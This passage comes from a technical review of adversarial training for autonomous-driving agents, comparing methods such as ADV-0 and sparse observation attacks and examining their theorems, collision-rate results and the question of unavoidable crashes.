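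Judged only by the crashes they caused, the handwritten manoeuvres were a stronger attack than ADV-0. They made a driver trained on recorded traffic crash in 69.6% of runs, compared with 40.7% for ADV-0 and 36.8% for CAT. The handwritten manoeuvres could cause more crashes because they were not constrained by a traffic model. ADV-0 is only partly constrained by one, since the paths it chose scored slightly worse on a measure of realism than paths drawn at random from the traffic model (11.4 against 9.8, where lower is better).

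The paper proves convergence to a Nash equilibrium, but only for an idealised game. The algorithm used in the experiments is an approximation, as the appendix acknowledges. The proof assumes that both players optimise exactly, whereas the calculation in step 2 only estimates returns. The proof also lets the adversary choose again in every state, but in the experiments it commits to one of 32 paths in advance. Finally, the proof includes the realism penalty in the driver's own value, while the experiments leave it out of the driver's reward.

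A second theorem bounds how much worse the driver could do in real traffic than against the adversary:

$$J_{\text{real}} \ge J_{\text{adv}} - \frac{\sqrt{2}\,\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,V_{\max}\sqrt{D}.$$

Here $D$ is the average divergence from the traffic model, and $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible size of a return. At the discount used in the experiments, $\gamma = 0.99$, the fraction is 140. The paper reports a divergence of 0.27 after a long training run, at which the bound subtracts about $73\,V_{\max}$. No return can be lower than $-V_{\max}$, so the bound gives no information unless $D$ is below about 0.0002. It also assumes that the traffic model closely matches real traffic.

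### Attacks at a few critical moments

A driver can be safe for most of a journey and still crash because of one bad decision at a junction. *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets its adversary attack in at most 5 of the 30 time steps in a run. The adversary alters the 26 numbers that the driver observes, such as the speeds and distances of nearby cars, but not the traffic or the car's dynamics, so it belongs to the third kind of attacker described at the start.

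The adversary decides when to attack and what acceleration it wants the driver to choose. A calculation using the driver's network then finds a small change to the observation that brings the driver's action close to that target. The attack's realism comes from limits on the number of attacks and on the change to each observed value, but the altered values need not describe a traffic situation that could occur.

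The driver has to turn left across traffic in the simulator SUMO, controlling only its acceleration. It stores attacked and normal time steps separately and draws half of each training batch from each store, because attacks would otherwise be too rare to learn from. Its response to an altered observation must also stay close to its response to the true one.

The table compares collision rates with those of three of the six baselines. SAC-Lag, which adds a safety constraint to ordinary training, performed best of the baselines under attack. DARRL trains with attacks at every step, and PPO uses ordinary training.

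| Largest change to each number | New method | SAC-Lag | DARRL | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0% | 3.7% | 18.3% | 0% |
| 0.03 | 3.7% | 31.8% | 51.8% | 82.2% |
| 0.05 | 4.4% | 50.5% | 57.8% | 87.3% |
| 0.07 | 38.7% | 61.3% | 65.2% | 90.0% |

The advantage over SAC-Lag is 28, 46 and 23 percentage points at the three strengths. Lower speed is part of the trade-off. Without attacks, the new driver averages 11.0 metres per second, compared with 13.0 for PPO.

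To test whether rare attacks make better training than constant ones, Wei and colleagues trained a second version of their driver with attacks at every step. When both versions then faced constant attacks, the one trained on rare attacks had a collision rate 26.8 percentage points lower, but its rate of completed turns was 6.5 points lower. The share of its runs that ended with neither a collision nor a completed turn must therefore have been about 33 points higher. The driver was safer partly because it waited, which at a real junction is better than a collision but still a failure. Wei and colleagues expect their alternating training to converge on a robust policy but do not prove it.

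The two 2026 methods give the adversary different goals. Wei and colleagues reward theirs only for collisions, since an adversary in a zero-sum game could waste its attacks on slowing the car down. ADV-0 targets the driver's whole return to find other failures as well, such as stalling or leaving the road. In a test of ADV-0's attacks, choosing paths by estimated return caused failures other than collisions in 21% of runs, compared with 8% when only collisions counted. Drivers trained on the broader attacks also crashed in 24.0% of runs, compared with 27.0% for those trained on the collision-only attacks. These results favour the broader goal for traffic, but Wei and colleagues did not try a zero-sum version of their own method, so it is unclear whether the broader goal would also be better for rare attacks on observations.

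### Crashes that the driver could not avoid

Suppose a car travels at 30 metres per second, 20 metres behind another car that is doing 20. The lead car brakes as hard as it can. Even a driver who reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes equally hard will hit it. Wang and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring a starting gap of at least

$$s_{\text{safe}} = \frac{v_f^2 - v_l^2}{2a_{\max}} + v_f\,\delta,$$

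where $v_f$ and $v_l$ are the speeds of the following and leading cars, $a_{\max}$ is the hardest possible braking and $\delta$ is the reaction time. With their values of 10 metres per second squared and 0.3 seconds, the gap in this example must be at least $25 + 9 = 34$ metres. Any crash after that is the follower's fault, in the sense that a better driver could have prevented it.

The definition of exploitability makes the same distinction. If an adversary can ram any car whatever its driver does, the minimax value of the game is a certain crash. Every driver then crashes in every run but has an exploitability of zero. A crash rate shows a weakness in a driver only if the best possible driver would crash less often against the same traffic.

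On a road with several lanes, another car can cut in at any time, so a safe starting gap is not enough. ADV-0's realism penalty makes such cut-ins less likely, but it does not account for whether the driver could have escaped or whether the other car obeyed traffic law. The adversary's car also follows a fixed path once the run begins, so it will drive into a stopped vehicle that a human would have braked for.

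Some of the crashes in ADV-0's tests were avoidable, since training reduced the crash rate under its attacks from 37.4% to 28.9% without changing the car's controls. It is unknown how many of the rest were avoidable. One could check by giving a planner the adversary's path in advance and seeing whether it can avoid the crash. Training on unavoidable crashes may teach the driver to avoid busy junctions.

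### Training against one adversary and testing against the other

No published experiment, in driving or elsewhere, appears to have trained an agent against one kind of adversary and tested it against a trained adversary of the other kind. Ma and colleagues tested their drivers only with disturbances and altered cars. Both adversaries in the falsification study drove the lead car.

The ADV-0 paper deliberately leaves dynamics adversaries out of its comparison, for two reasons. It says that methods such as that of Pinto and colleagues mainly alter observations or state vectors, but their adversary pushed on robots' bodies. It also reports that a standard reinforcement learning adversary, trained from scratch to produce traffic paths, failed to converge in preliminary experiments. That is a reason not to use such an adversary for traffic, but drivers trained to withstand steering errors or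 poor grip could still have been tested.

The closest result comes from Bansal and colleagues, whose sumo agents had trained only against opponents but withstood unfamiliar wind better than agents trained to walk. OpenAI's *Competitive self-play* presents this as transfer learning, the use of skills from one setting in another. But the wind was not a learned adversary, and the walking agents had never trained to resist a push. Sumo opponents push each other, so the sumo agents had practised something similar to resisting wind. A driving agent trained against traffic gets no such practice with wind or ice, because other cars affect it mostly by getting in its way.

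Nobody seems to have run the reverse test, in which an agent hardened against forces faces an adversarial policy. Driving would suit both tests. Researchers could train one driving agent against an adversary that controls grip and steering errors, and give another the same amount of training against an adversary that drives a nearby car. They would then freeze both agents and train a new adversary of each kind against each of them.
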